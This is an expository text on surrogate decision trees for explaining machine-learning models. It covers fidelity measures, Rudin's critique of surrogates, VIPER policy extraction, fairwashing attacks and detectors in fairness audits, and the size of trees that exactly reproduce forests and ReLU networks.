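Herbinger and colleagues suggest reducing the number of regions in GRANITE by leaving pairwise interactions intact and splitting only to remove interactions among three or more variables. On the bicycle data, this produced a single split, between working days and other days. Each side had a two-dimensional plot of how hour and temperature jointly affected rentals. There were fewer regions to remember, but each plot was harder to read than a curve.

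## Fidelity between a tree and a model

People who use a surrogate tree to learn about a model depend on the tree's fidelity, because wherever the two disagree, the tree's rules describe the model incorrectly. But a high fidelity score can mislead, because it depends on how disagreements are counted and which inputs are tested. A high score also doesn't show that the tree predicts real outcomes well or uses the same features as the model.

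### Measures of agreement

Fidelity, the share of inputs on which a tree and a model agree, can hide large differences between trees when one class is rare. Suppose a bank's fraud model flags 40 of 1,000 customers. A tree with a single leaf, which flags nobody, has a fidelity of 96%. A second tree flags 30 of the model's 40 customers and 20 others. It disagrees with the model on 30 customers, the 10 it misses and the 20 it adds, so its fidelity is 97%. This is only one percentage point higher than the first tree's, even though the second tree finds three quarters of the customers the model flags and the first finds none.

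The F1 score separates them better:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

Here $a$ is the number of customers that both the tree and the model flag, $b$ the number that only the tree flags, and $c$ the number that only the model flags. The empty tree scores 0 and the other tree scores $60/90 \approx 0.67$. These scores depend on which class counts as positive. If the positive class were "not flagged", the two trees would score 0.980 and 0.984.

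When the outputs are numbers, $R^2$ compares the tree's errors with those of always predicting the model's average output. A tree that copies the model perfectly scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and a tree that does worse than that scores below 0.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, extends this idea to any reference predictor $r$:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(T, f)}{D_\mu(r, f)}$$

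where $T$ is the tree, $f$ is the model, and $D_\mu$ is the average squared difference between two predictors' outputs over a distribution of inputs $\mu$. With the model's average output as the reference, the formula gives $R^2$. If the classes are coded as 0 and 1, $D_\mu$ is simply the share of disagreements. With "flag nobody" as the reference, the empty tree in the fraud example has a skill of 0 and the other tree has $1 - 0.03/0.04 = 0.25$.

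This correction changes the ranking of the depth-three trees that State and colleagues fitted to XGBoost. If each ensemble's labels divide in about the same proportions as the true classes, the tree for Give Me Some Credit, with 98.3% agreement, has a skill of about 0.76. The Australian tree has a slightly higher skill, 0.78, with only 90.5% agreement. The South German tree has a skill of 0.22.

Comparing classes also hides differences in confidence. Burger points out that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label. A tree could match every label without showing that the model's probability was close to 0.5 for half of the people it flagged.

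### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity puts only loose limits on how well a tree predicts real outcomes. Suppose there are two classes, a model classifies 85% of cases correctly, and a tree agrees with the model on 92% of cases. The tree's accuracy could be as low as 77%, if every disagreement is on a case the model got right, or as high as 93%, if every disagreement corrects one of the model's mistakes.

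Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested how far the two can diverge. He trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear equation to the network's outputs. The surrogates in his experiments were all linear, but the same question arises for trees. This one had a fidelity of 0.92, measured by $R^2$, yet it predicted the true costs worse than an ordinary linear model trained on them directly:

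| Model | $R^2$ on true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The network outperformed the ordinary linear model by 0.09, and the surrogate failed to reproduce 0.08 of the network's behaviour. These amounts are similar, so a surrogate can match most of what a network does and still miss what makes it better than a linear model.

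The gap between the two linear models is surprisingly large, though. With enough data, a linear fit to the network's outputs and a linear fit to the true costs can differ only if the network's errors follow a linear trend. To lower the surrogate's score by 0.11, that trend would have to account for most of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the models were fitted and tested.

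Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linear surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in this range and among the 10% of homes with the highest incomes. In the middle range, the network's typical error was 0.52 and the surrogate's was 0.72. Among the highest-income homes, the network's error rose to 0.93, while the surrogate's was 0.84. Fidelity stayed the same even though the network had become unreliable and less accurate than the surrogate.

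### The same answers from different features

A surrogate that agrees with a model almost everywhere may still reach its predictions differently. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the model predicts an arrest because the defendant is Black.

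Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. The race term in ProPublica's model may have compensated for the poor fit of a straight line in age, and COMPAS may depend on race only through other features correlated with it.

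Two equally faithful trees can also use different features. Suppose a model flags anyone with more than three previous arrests. One tree splits on whether a person was first arrested before age 18, and another on whether the person has a job. Neither tree uses the number of arrests, yet each agrees with the model on 900 of 1,000 people. The trees could disagree with each other on as many as 200 people, and their fidelity gives no reason to prefer either one.

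Burger found a similar problem in local explanations of a random forest trained on the Adult Income data. He applied LIME's fitting procedure to 250 people, varying how it generated the altered copies of each person's data. The surrogates' coefficients changed, but their agreement with the forest on new inputs did not change as much.

Someone who can query the model can test directly whether it uses a feature by changing that feature and holding the others fixed. If switching a defendant's recorded race never changes the output, the model does not use that field. However, a surrogate that matches the model on ordinary data may not match it on these altered inputs.

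### The choice of test inputs

An average over all inputs gives little weight to rare ones. If the input space is divided into regions $A_1, \ldots, A_K$, then, as Burger shows, the total disagreement is

$$D_\mu(T, f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\, D_{\mu \mid A_k}(T, f)$$

which weights the disagreement in each region by the share of inputs that fall there. For example, suppose a lender's model approves anyone who leaves the income field blank, and one applicant in 10,000 does. A tree without this rule could have a fidelity of 99.99%. If applicants learned about the flaw and began leaving the field blank, the tree would suddenly be wrong about many of them, although neither the tree nor the model had changed.

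Burger measured the effect on a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. He picked 50 locations where the network was almost undecided and fitted a surrogate around each. Across the whole neighbourhood of each location, the average squared difference between the surrogates' and the network's probabilities was 0.0536. Close to the locations, this error rose to 0.1094, and the surrogates' skill fell from 0.742 to 0.258. Only about 4% of the test inputs lay that close, so they hardly affected the overall score. A global tree could likewise match the model well on average but poorly for borderline applicants, for whom an explanation often matters most.

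Artificial test inputs can fill in rare regions, but many of them may be impossible. Burger made altered copies of records in the Adult Income data by adding normally distributed noise to five numerical features. About 73% of the copies broke a physical constraint, apparently most often because capital gain or loss became negative. Most people in the data have zero for both, so symmetrical noise makes each negative about half the time, and at least one of them negative about three quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. A fidelity score on these copies would mostly measure agreement between the tree and the model on impossible records.

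Resampling whole records from real data avoids impossible values but cannot show how closely the tree matches the model on unfamiliar inputs. No single input distribution is suitable for every question, so a useful fidelity report has to specify the inputs and include separate scores for any regions that matter.

### VIPER and the cost of a disagreement

The share of agreement also counts all mistakes equally. In the earlier pole-balancing example, two trees with similar agreement got very different scores, because a few wrong pushes can make the pole fall. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this problem with an algorithm called VIPER, which weights disagreements by how much they could lower the score.

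VIPER imitates a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation, or state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the original policy. Let $V(s)$ be the reward from following the original policy from the start. If a tree chooses action $T(s)$, its loss in that state is

$$\ell(s, T) = V(s) - Q(s, T(s))$$

When the tree and the original policy choose different actions, the loss is the reward given up by taking the tree's action. This loss is zero if the disagreement is harmless and equals all the reward that would have followed if the pole falls. Bastani and colleagues prove that the average loss over the states the tree visits, multiplied by the number of steps, equals the total reward the tree gives up compared with the original policy.

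They also give an example in which the policy that agrees more often with the original earns less. A corridor has a large prize through a side door near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The original policy walks left from nearly everywhere, then goes through the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with it in every state but one, but misses the door and so earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with it almost everywhere but collects the slightly smaller prize.

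To build a tree, VIPER starts with states that a neural network visits while it controls the system. It then repeats these steps:

1. Resample the collected states, choosing each with probability proportional to $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, the most that a wrong action there could cost.
2. Fit a CART tree to the network's actions in those states.
3. Let the tree take control, record the states it reaches, and add them to the data with the network's actions as labels.

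The last step is necessary because a tree's mistakes can lead it into states that the network never visits. The relevant distribution of inputs therefore depends on the tree itself. Letting the imitator take control comes from an older algorithm, DAGGER, which gives every disagreement the same weight. VIPER needed far smaller trees to reach the same score in the video game Pong, where a perfect score is 21:

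| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER was designed mainly to produce policies that software can check. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in testing, as the network did. But a program that searched all possible starting positions found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position. After Bastani and colleagues added one split to the tree, the program proved that the tree would never lose. The proof doesn't cover the network, which may have failures that nobody has found, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree instead.

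A tree that a program can check may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deeper trees fail Lipton's test of simulatability for this reason. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. The weights can also be hard to obtain outside control problems, because a lender, for example, would have to decide how much worse it is to misdescribe a rejection than an approval.

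### Rudin's argument against surrogates

Rudin's objection to surrogates is more basic than a complaint about how people measure fidelity. She argues that any explanation of a black box by a separate model is either unnecessary or wrong. Her argument has four premises:

1. If a surrogate agreed with the black box on every input, people could use the surrogate and would not need the black box.
2. If it does not agree on every input, it is wrong about the black box somewhere. With 90% agreement, it is wrong about one case in ten.
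3. People who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct cannot know whether to trust the explanation or the black box.
4. For high-stakes decisions, it is usually possible to train a readable model that is as accurate as the black box.

She concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

The first premise fits some of VIPER's results well. On a version of the pole-balancing task, a tree with one split earned the same perfect score as the neural network, so the network was no longer needed. But a surrogate that agrees perfectly with its model can still be unreadable. A single tree compiled from a random forest copies the forest exactly but may be far too large for anyone to understand. A black box can also be useful for training a tree even if nobody needs it afterwards, as the networks were for TREPAN's trees.

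The third premise is too strong when people can query both models, because they can run the tree and the black box on a particular case and check whether the outputs match. A match still does not show that the black box computed its output in the same way as the tree, so the worry remains for anyone who wants to know why the black box produced that output.

Most of the practical dispute is about the fourth premise, which Rudin limits mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set. Understanding the results led to larger gains because it helped her team correct errors in the data.

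Her best-known comparison is between COMPAS and a short list of rules found by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best such list. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a secret model need not be more accurate than a simple public one, but weaker evidence that the same is true of models too complicated to understand.

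Rudin also has objections that do not depend on fidelity. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong on a 130-item form, more than half of the forms will contain an error. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges who cannot see inside COMPAS may not know that they have to consider the seriousness themselves.

She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the stronger proposal as putting the burden of proof on the organisation using the black box, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely if ever be used for high-stakes decisions.

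### Replies to Rudin

Many people who need an explanation of a model did not choose it. A defendant cannot replace COMPAS with three rules, and a regulator may have to investigate a lender's model as it is. If outsiders have enough of a model's decisions and know which group each person belongs to, they can calculate how much more often it rejects one group than another without using a surrogate. They need more than these rates to find out which rule produces the difference, and the dispute over ProPublica's analysis shows how a surrogate can identify the wrong rule.

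An explanation can also be useful without being complete. Rudin herself describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared in the images and identified the type of equipment. She writes that even an explanation of the black box would have exposed the problem. The explanation would not have needed perfect fidelity, and the researchers could have confirmed the network's reliance on the word by removing it and checking the output. Finding nothing suspicious in a surrogate tree is much less informative, because the tree may have left out the rule that matters.

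Part of Rudin's objection is to the word "explanation". She proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would make it clearer that they describe a model's outputs and not necessarily how it calculates them.

Readable models do not match black boxes on every task. Vidal and Ferry consider explanation methods particularly important where a transparent model is not feasible, although they warn that explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. In half-cheetah, a simulated running task, a VIPER tree scored 4,014, slightly below the neural network's 4,189, and with 9,757 nodes it was still far too large to read. Breiman's forest for recognising letters also did much better than its individual trees.

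Neither of these is a high-stakes decision. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes tasks might require a black box, but says she has not found such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Vidal and Ferry note that many tasks have several models that predict almost equally well with different features or structures, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is readable. The only way to find out whether a particular task has a readable model that predicts well is to try to build one, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

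### Fairwashing

If many surrogates match a model about equally well, a dishonest company can choose the one that makes the model look best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, named this practice and showed how to do it systematically. They measured a model's unfairness as the difference in how often it gives two groups a favourable answer:

$$\bigl|\Pr[\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 1] - \Pr[\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 0]\bigr|$$

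where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $s$ is the person's group.

A surrogate can hide such a gap and still have high fidelity. Suppose the gap is 13 percentage points and the smaller group makes up a third of the population. Changing the answers for 13% of that group closes the gap but affects only 4.3% of all people. A surrogate with more than 95% fidelity could therefore make an unfair model look perfectly fair.

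Aïvodji and colleagues' algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists, which are equivalent to decision trees with a single long branch. It minimises

$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

and produces many candidates from which the company can choose. The researchers imagined a group of people who sue over a model's decisions and demand an explanation. For random forests trained on two data sets, they selected the most faithful rule list that was at most half as unfair as the forest:

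| Data set | Unfairness of forest | Unfairness of surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| ProPublica's arrest data | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

A feature-importance tool ranked gender second for the Adult Income forest but last for its surrogate. On the arrest data, race fell from fifth for the model to thirteenth for its surrogate. An auditor might reject the arrest surrogate because its fidelity is so low, but could easily accept the Adult Income surrogate as an ordinary approximation.

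Explaining one decision at a time makes the deception easier. The forest rejected some women in the Adult Income dataset whose neighbourhoods showed unfairness above 0.05. For every one of them, LaundryML found a local surrogate that gave the same answer as the forest but had an unfairness of zero.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested more models and measures of fairness. It found logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the model but still had a fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on COMPAS data and 90% on credit card defaults. The credit card result is less alarming than it looks, because those models had gaps of only 0.01 to 0.04 to begin with. On the COMPAS data the gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, so halving them hid much more unfairness.

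The manipulated surrogates did almost as well on people outside the group that sued, so testing on those people would be unlikely to expose them to an auditor. A surrogate that matched a neural network on 95% of Adult Income cases also matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%, so a company could keep using it after replacing the network. Aïvodji and colleagues concluded that fidelity alone cannot reveal fairwashing. They suggested calculating the full range of unfairness among surrogates with high fidelity, because a wide range gives whoever picks the surrogate a lot of freedom to mislead.

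### Detecting a manipulated surrogate

A surrogate that hides unfairness has to make different mistakes about different groups. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) uses this to build the detector FRAUD-Detect. For each group, it calculates how often the surrogate approves people whom the black box approved ($T^+$) and people whom the black box rejected ($F^+$). It then combines the differences between the groups into a single number, and a large number is a sign of manipulation.

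The detector cannot simply look for a surrogate that seems fairer than its model, because honest surrogates often do. If $T^+$ and $F^+$ are the same for both groups, then

$$\text{gap in surrogate} = (T^+ - F^+) \times \text{gap in model}$$

Suppose a model approves 50% of men and 30% of women. A surrogate built in good faith approves 90% of the people the model approved and 5% of those it rejected, regardless of sex. It approves 47.5% of men and 30.5% of women, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 17. Any imperfect surrogate with the same error rates for both groups understates the unfairness. A surrogate whose error rates differ between groups could exaggerate it, but a company would have no reason to present one that did.

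In a test with decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS data, halving the trees' gap made the detector's number four times as large. Shamsabadi and colleagues then considered a company that knows about the detector and tries to stay below its threshold. For a model with a gap of 0.214, a logistic regression with no gap could pass a threshold of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest one that could pass had a gap of 0.107, so the company could still hide half of the unfairness. A lower threshold would allow less deception but might also flag honest surrogates.

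A company can also build the deception into the black box. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes models that are biased on real data but produce LIME explanations and Shapley values that look unbiased, because those methods query the model on artificial inputs. A surrogate tree grown from artificial inputs could miss the bias for the same reason. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated an attack of this kind and tested AXE, a measure of explanation quality, which always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones.

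The company could also give the auditor false answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) checks a model's answers against a second source of data. On the Adult Income dataset, this check detected manipulation 80% of the time when answers were randomly changed and 57% of the time when scores were shifted.

Even truthful answers cover only the cases that the auditor examines. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that passes an audit and then switches to a model that gives the same answers on the audited cases but different ones elsewhere. They prove that if the auditor examines $B$ people, the company can increase the gap by at least

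$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people whose answers it could change to widen the gap and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. Suppose there are two groups of 500, and the original model approves 300 people in one and 250 in the other. The company could widen the gap by approving the other 200 people in the first group and rejecting the 250 approved in the second, so $N = 450$. After an audit of 100 people, it could still raise the gap from 0.10 to 0.80. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to examine 450 of the 1,000 people.

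This result assumes that the company can build a model with any pattern of answers. In experiments with logistic regressions and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases than the formula gives. Larger audits reduced the increases further but did not eliminate them.

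## How small a faithful tree can be

Adding leaves to a surrogate tree usually raises its fidelity, but it also gives people more to read. The number of leaves a faithful tree needs depends on how complicated the model is and on what the splits can test, so even a model with a one-line formula can require a tree with thousands of leaves.

### Leaves, splits, depth and symbols

People measure a tree's compactness by its number of leaves, number of splits, depth or the number of symbols needed to write it down. The first two measures are equivalent, because a tree of yes-or-no questions with $L$ leaves has $L-1$ splits. Trees with the same number of leaves can differ in depth. With 16 leaves, a balanced tree has a depth of 4, while a tree in which every split sends one group to a leaf has a depth of 15. Written out as 16 if-then rules, the balanced tree contains 64 conditions and the lopsided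 one 135. The lopsided tree may still be easier to use if most cases reach a leaf within the first few splits.

Counting symbols matters when one split can hold several conditions, as TREPAN's m-of-n splits do. One such split can test whether at least 5 of 10 conditions hold using ten symbols, but a tree needs 461 ordinary splits to express the same rule.

Minimising a tree's depth can leave it with many more leaves than it needs, and minimising its leaves can make it much deeper. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents a method for finding the smallest single tree that gives exactly the same answers as a random forest. For forests trained on breast cancer data, the shallowest such tree had an average depth of 12.5 and 2,279 leaves. The tree with the fewest leaves had 890, but its depth was 18. Minimising depth first and leaves second kept the depth at 12.5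 with 1,042 leaves, fewer than half as many as the first tree.

### Putting a price on leaves

Once someone has chosen a measure, such as the number of leaves $|T|$, the trade-off between fidelity and size becomes a single problem:

$$\min_T \; D(T, f) + \lambda\,|T|$$

Here $D(T,f)$ is the share of inputs on which the tree and the model disagree, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each leaf. Vidal and Ferry give a general version that allows other measures of fidelity and simplicity. The formula is CART's pruning rule with disagreement in place of error.

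Suppose the best trees with 4, 8 and 30 leaves disagree with a model on 10%, 6% and 4% of inputs. Going from 4 leaves to 8 reduces disagreement by one percentage point per added leaf, and going from 8 to 30 reduces it by about 0.09 points per added leaf. The formula therefore picks the smallest tree if $\lambda$ is above 0.01, the largest if it is below about 0.0009, and the middle one otherwise. The right $\lambda$ depends on how much someone is willing to read for a small gain in fidelity, so the data can't determine it.

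Limiting a tree's size can select a different tree than penalizing size does. Suppose a fourth tree has 20 leaves and disagrees on 5.5% of inputs. No value of $\lambda$ selects it, because either the 8-leaf or the 30-leaf tree always has a lower total. But it is the best of the four for someone who will read at most 20 leaves.

Tree size also varies when the stopping rule is fixed. In the smooth simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, SLIM stopped splitting when another split would improve the fit too little. At the middle setting of this rule, trees fitted to XGBoost averaged 7.3 leaves but ranged from 2 to 14 over 100 runs.

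### A diagonal boundary

Some simple functions need large trees. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$, and both features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. On a plot of the two features, the model's boundary is the diagonal of a square. An ordinary split tests only one feature, so it cuts the square vertically or horizontally, and the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

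One way to build the staircase is to cut the square into $m$ vertical strips of equal width and then split each strip once on $x_2$, at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. This takes $2m$ leaves. In each strip the tree is wrong in two small triangles, each with two sides of length $1/(2m)$ and therefore an area of $1/(8m^2)$. Over all $m$ strips, the error is

$$m \times 2 \times \frac{1}{8m^2} = \frac{1}{4m}$$

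| Leaves | Share of inputs misclassified |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.1% |

No other arrangement of ordinary splits with $L$ leaves has a smaller error. If a leaf contains a stretch of the diagonal that is $w$ wide, it also contains the square of side $w$ around that stretch. The model's output is "yes" in half of this square and "no" in the other half, so the leaf is wrong on an area of at least $w^2/2$. The widths add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when the $L$ leaves each contain a stretch of width $1/L$. The total is then $1/(2L)$, the same as the error of the strips.

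With a penalty of $\lambda$ per leaf, the best tree has about $1/\sqrt{2\lambda}$ leaves, so a penalty of 0.0002 gives a tree with about 50 leaves. If a split could test whether $x_1 - x_2$ is positive, a tree with two leaves would reproduce the model perfectly.

### An odd number of bits

A second simple function is even harder for a tree. The model takes $n$ bits and outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are on, so flipping any one bit changes the output. If a path through the tree leaves some bit untested, flipping that bit changes the model's output but keeps the input in the same leaf, so the leaf is wrong on half of its inputs. An exact tree therefore has to test every bit on every path, which takes $2^n$ leaves, or 1,024 for 10 bits and more than a million for 20.

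Allowing a few errors makes the staircase tree much smaller but hardly helps here. If all inputs are equally likely, a tree that is right 99% of the time must test every bit for at least 98% of inputs. With 10 bits, that takes at least 1,004 leaves.

The tree is so large because its branches cannot rejoin. After checking five bits, a person needs to remember only whether the count so far is odd or even, but the tree has a separate branch for each of the 32 possible combinations. Vidal and Ferry describe decision diagrams, in which branches can merge, as a compact way to express such rules. For 10 bits, a diagram needs 19 decision points, one for the first bit and two for each of the others.

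### When the splits do not suit the model

A large surrogate tree is weak evidence that a model is complicated, because the model may compare features with each other or count them, while each split in the tree can only compare one feature with a fixed threshold.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) describes a policy for choosing which kind of fruit to pick. Storm, a program for analysing systems that involve chance, computed the policy, and converting it to a decision tree gave 15 layers. According to the paper, the tree was this large because it could not test which kind of fruit was most plentiful and because the policy made arbitrary choices that no short rule describes. Once the tree could compare kinds of fruit, a search over different policies found one with a small tree in less than a minute. That tree picks the first kind if it is the most plentiful, otherwise checks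 the second kind in the same way, and so on. Both changes were needed, but someone explaining an existing black box can only add the comparisons, because searching for another policy replaces the one being explained.

*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) reports a similar case with neural networks that control simulated grazing animals. The researchers recorded each network's actions in 1,024 random situations, then fitted CART trees with up to 5, 10 or 20 splits. They also used a transformer, another kind of neural network, to write a formula for each policy. One formula picked the largest of four numbers: the amounts of grass to the left, ahead and to the right, and the animal's age, rescaled for comparison. The animal moved towards the most grass as long as that amount exceeded its rescaled age. An ordinary tree would need a staircase of splits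 to approximate each of these comparisons, and the researchers considered even a tree with five splits harder to understand than the formula.

Adding derived features can make a tree more faithful. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to neural networks that steer a team of drones towards targets on a grid. At a depth of 15, trees that used the drones' raw observations matched the networks' actions 78.2% of the time. Adding spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 89.4%. Features describing messages from other drones raised it to 94.7%, and features describing the state of the task raised it to 97.9%. Some of the gain came from extra information rather than better-suited splits, because the raw observations left out messages that the networks used.

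### One tree in place of a forest

For a random forest, it is possible to remove the disagreement entirely and ask how large the tree then has to be. Vidal and colleagues begin by collecting every threshold that the forest's trees use. These thresholds divide the input space into a grid of cells, and the forest gives a single answer throughout each cell. For a rectangular block of cells $R$, let $\Phi(R)$ be the smallest depth of a tree that matches the forest everywhere in the block. If the forest gives the same answer in all its cells, $\Phi(R) = 0$. Otherwise,

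$$\Phi(R) = 1 + \min_{\text{splits}} \max\bigl(\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\, \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\bigr)$$

The algorithm applies this formula to smaller and smaller blocks and stores each result for reuse. Eight features with five thresholds each give about 1.7 million cells and 38 billion blocks, so the algorithm also skips splits that cannot improve the result. It can rule out some of these splits because a block never needs a deeper tree than a larger block that contains it. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of features.

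Vidal and colleagues applied the method to forests of ten trees, each with a depth of at most three. The table gives averages over ten forests per data set:

| Data set | Leaves in forest | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest exact tree | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 37.1 | 119.9 | 31.2 |
| FICO credit data | 47.3 | 39.2 | 71.3 | 15.8 |
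| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 450.9 | 21.5 |

On three of the data sets, the smallest exact tree had fewer leaves than the forest it replaced, but on the breast cancer data it had almost 15 times as many.

A forest gives an answer even for inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man, and an exact tree may need splits to reproduce those answers. The last column shows how much of an exact tree can concern such inputs. For this column, Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training case on one of its sides, which eliminated 98% of the leaves for the breast cancer forests. The pruned trees still match the forest on every training case but may differ from it elsewhere. Their average accuracy on new cases was 0.803, compared with 0.804 for the forests.

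These forests were very small, whereas those in Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison had 500 trees. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) gives a worst-case limit on the size of the single tree. If a copy of the second tree is attached to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, $\ell$ trees with $s$ splits each become one tree with $(s+1)^\ell$ leaves. For ten trees with seven splits each, that is about 1.07 billion leaves. Vidal and colleagues' trees were far below this limit, but the 2023 paper proves that, for some data sets, any single tree must be exponentially larger than the smallest ensemble.

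A faster version of Vidal and colleagues' algorithm still produces a tree that matches the forest exactly, but doesn't guarantee the smallest one. It chooses each split using 1,000 randomly selected cells and makes a leaf only after proving that the forest gives the same answer throughout the region. It took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 234 seconds to find the tree with the fewest leaves, and its trees had about 20% more leaves.

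### Neural networks as trees

Many neural networks also have an exactly equivalent tree. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are positive, the rest of the calculation is linear. A tree can therefore test the units one by one, starting with the first layer, and put a linear formula in each leaf. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network (one in which signals travel only from input to output). *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) give algorithms for building it.

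A network with a single unit that computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ becomes a tree with one split, which tests whether $x_1 - x_2$ is positive. One leaf outputs $x_1 - x_2$ and the other outputs 0. This is the two-leaf tree that the diagonal model needed. Its split is oblique, meaning it tests a weighted sum of several features. With 20 features, each split may involve 20 weights, so even a tree with few leaves can take many symbols to write down.

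The number of leaves also grows quickly. A network with $T$ units has up to $2^T$ combinations of positive and non-positive units. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) cites a lower bound on the maximum number of linear pieces, which implies that some networks with two inputs and three layers of eight units have more than 9,000 pieces. The upper limit for these 24 units is $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that $M$ units are enough to represent an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves, so thirty units could represent a tree with about a billion leaves. The network stays small because its leaves share the same weights, whereas a written tree has to list every leaf separately.

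### Fidelity measured at different sizes

Most people who want to read a tree accept some disagreement. Farooq and Iqbal measured how the fidelity of their drone trees changed with depth, using all the derived features:

| Depth | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at most 1,024 | 91.2% |
| 12 | at most 4,096 | 95.4% |
| 15 | about 1,800 | 97.9% |
| 20 | about 4,200 | 98.3% |

The last step adds 2,400 leaves and reduces disagreement by 0.4 percentage points, so the 1,800-leaf tree is the better choice under any penalty above about 0.000002 per leaf. That tree is still far too large to read in full. Farooq and Iqbal intended it mainly for software that checks safety properties, and they suggest that human auditors extract the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to possible collisions.

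At 97.9% fidelity, a tree and its network choose different actions about four times in a flight of 200 steps. The estimated chance of a collision was still similar, at 0.3% with the trees and 0.2% with the networks, but the chance of reaching all three targets fell from 48.2% with the networks to 43.8% with the trees.

A larger surrogate can also be less faithful. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) compared a tree of 100 leaves with a forest of 100 trees, which had about 95,000 leaves in total. Both learned from a neural network that chooses how to reconnect parts of a power grid. The tree matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and the forest in 63.3%. The tree's choice was among the network's top three actions 99.9% of the time. The training labels were actions sampled at random according to the network's probabilities, and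 the paper suggests that the small tree learned the most common action while the forest blended the inconsistent labels.

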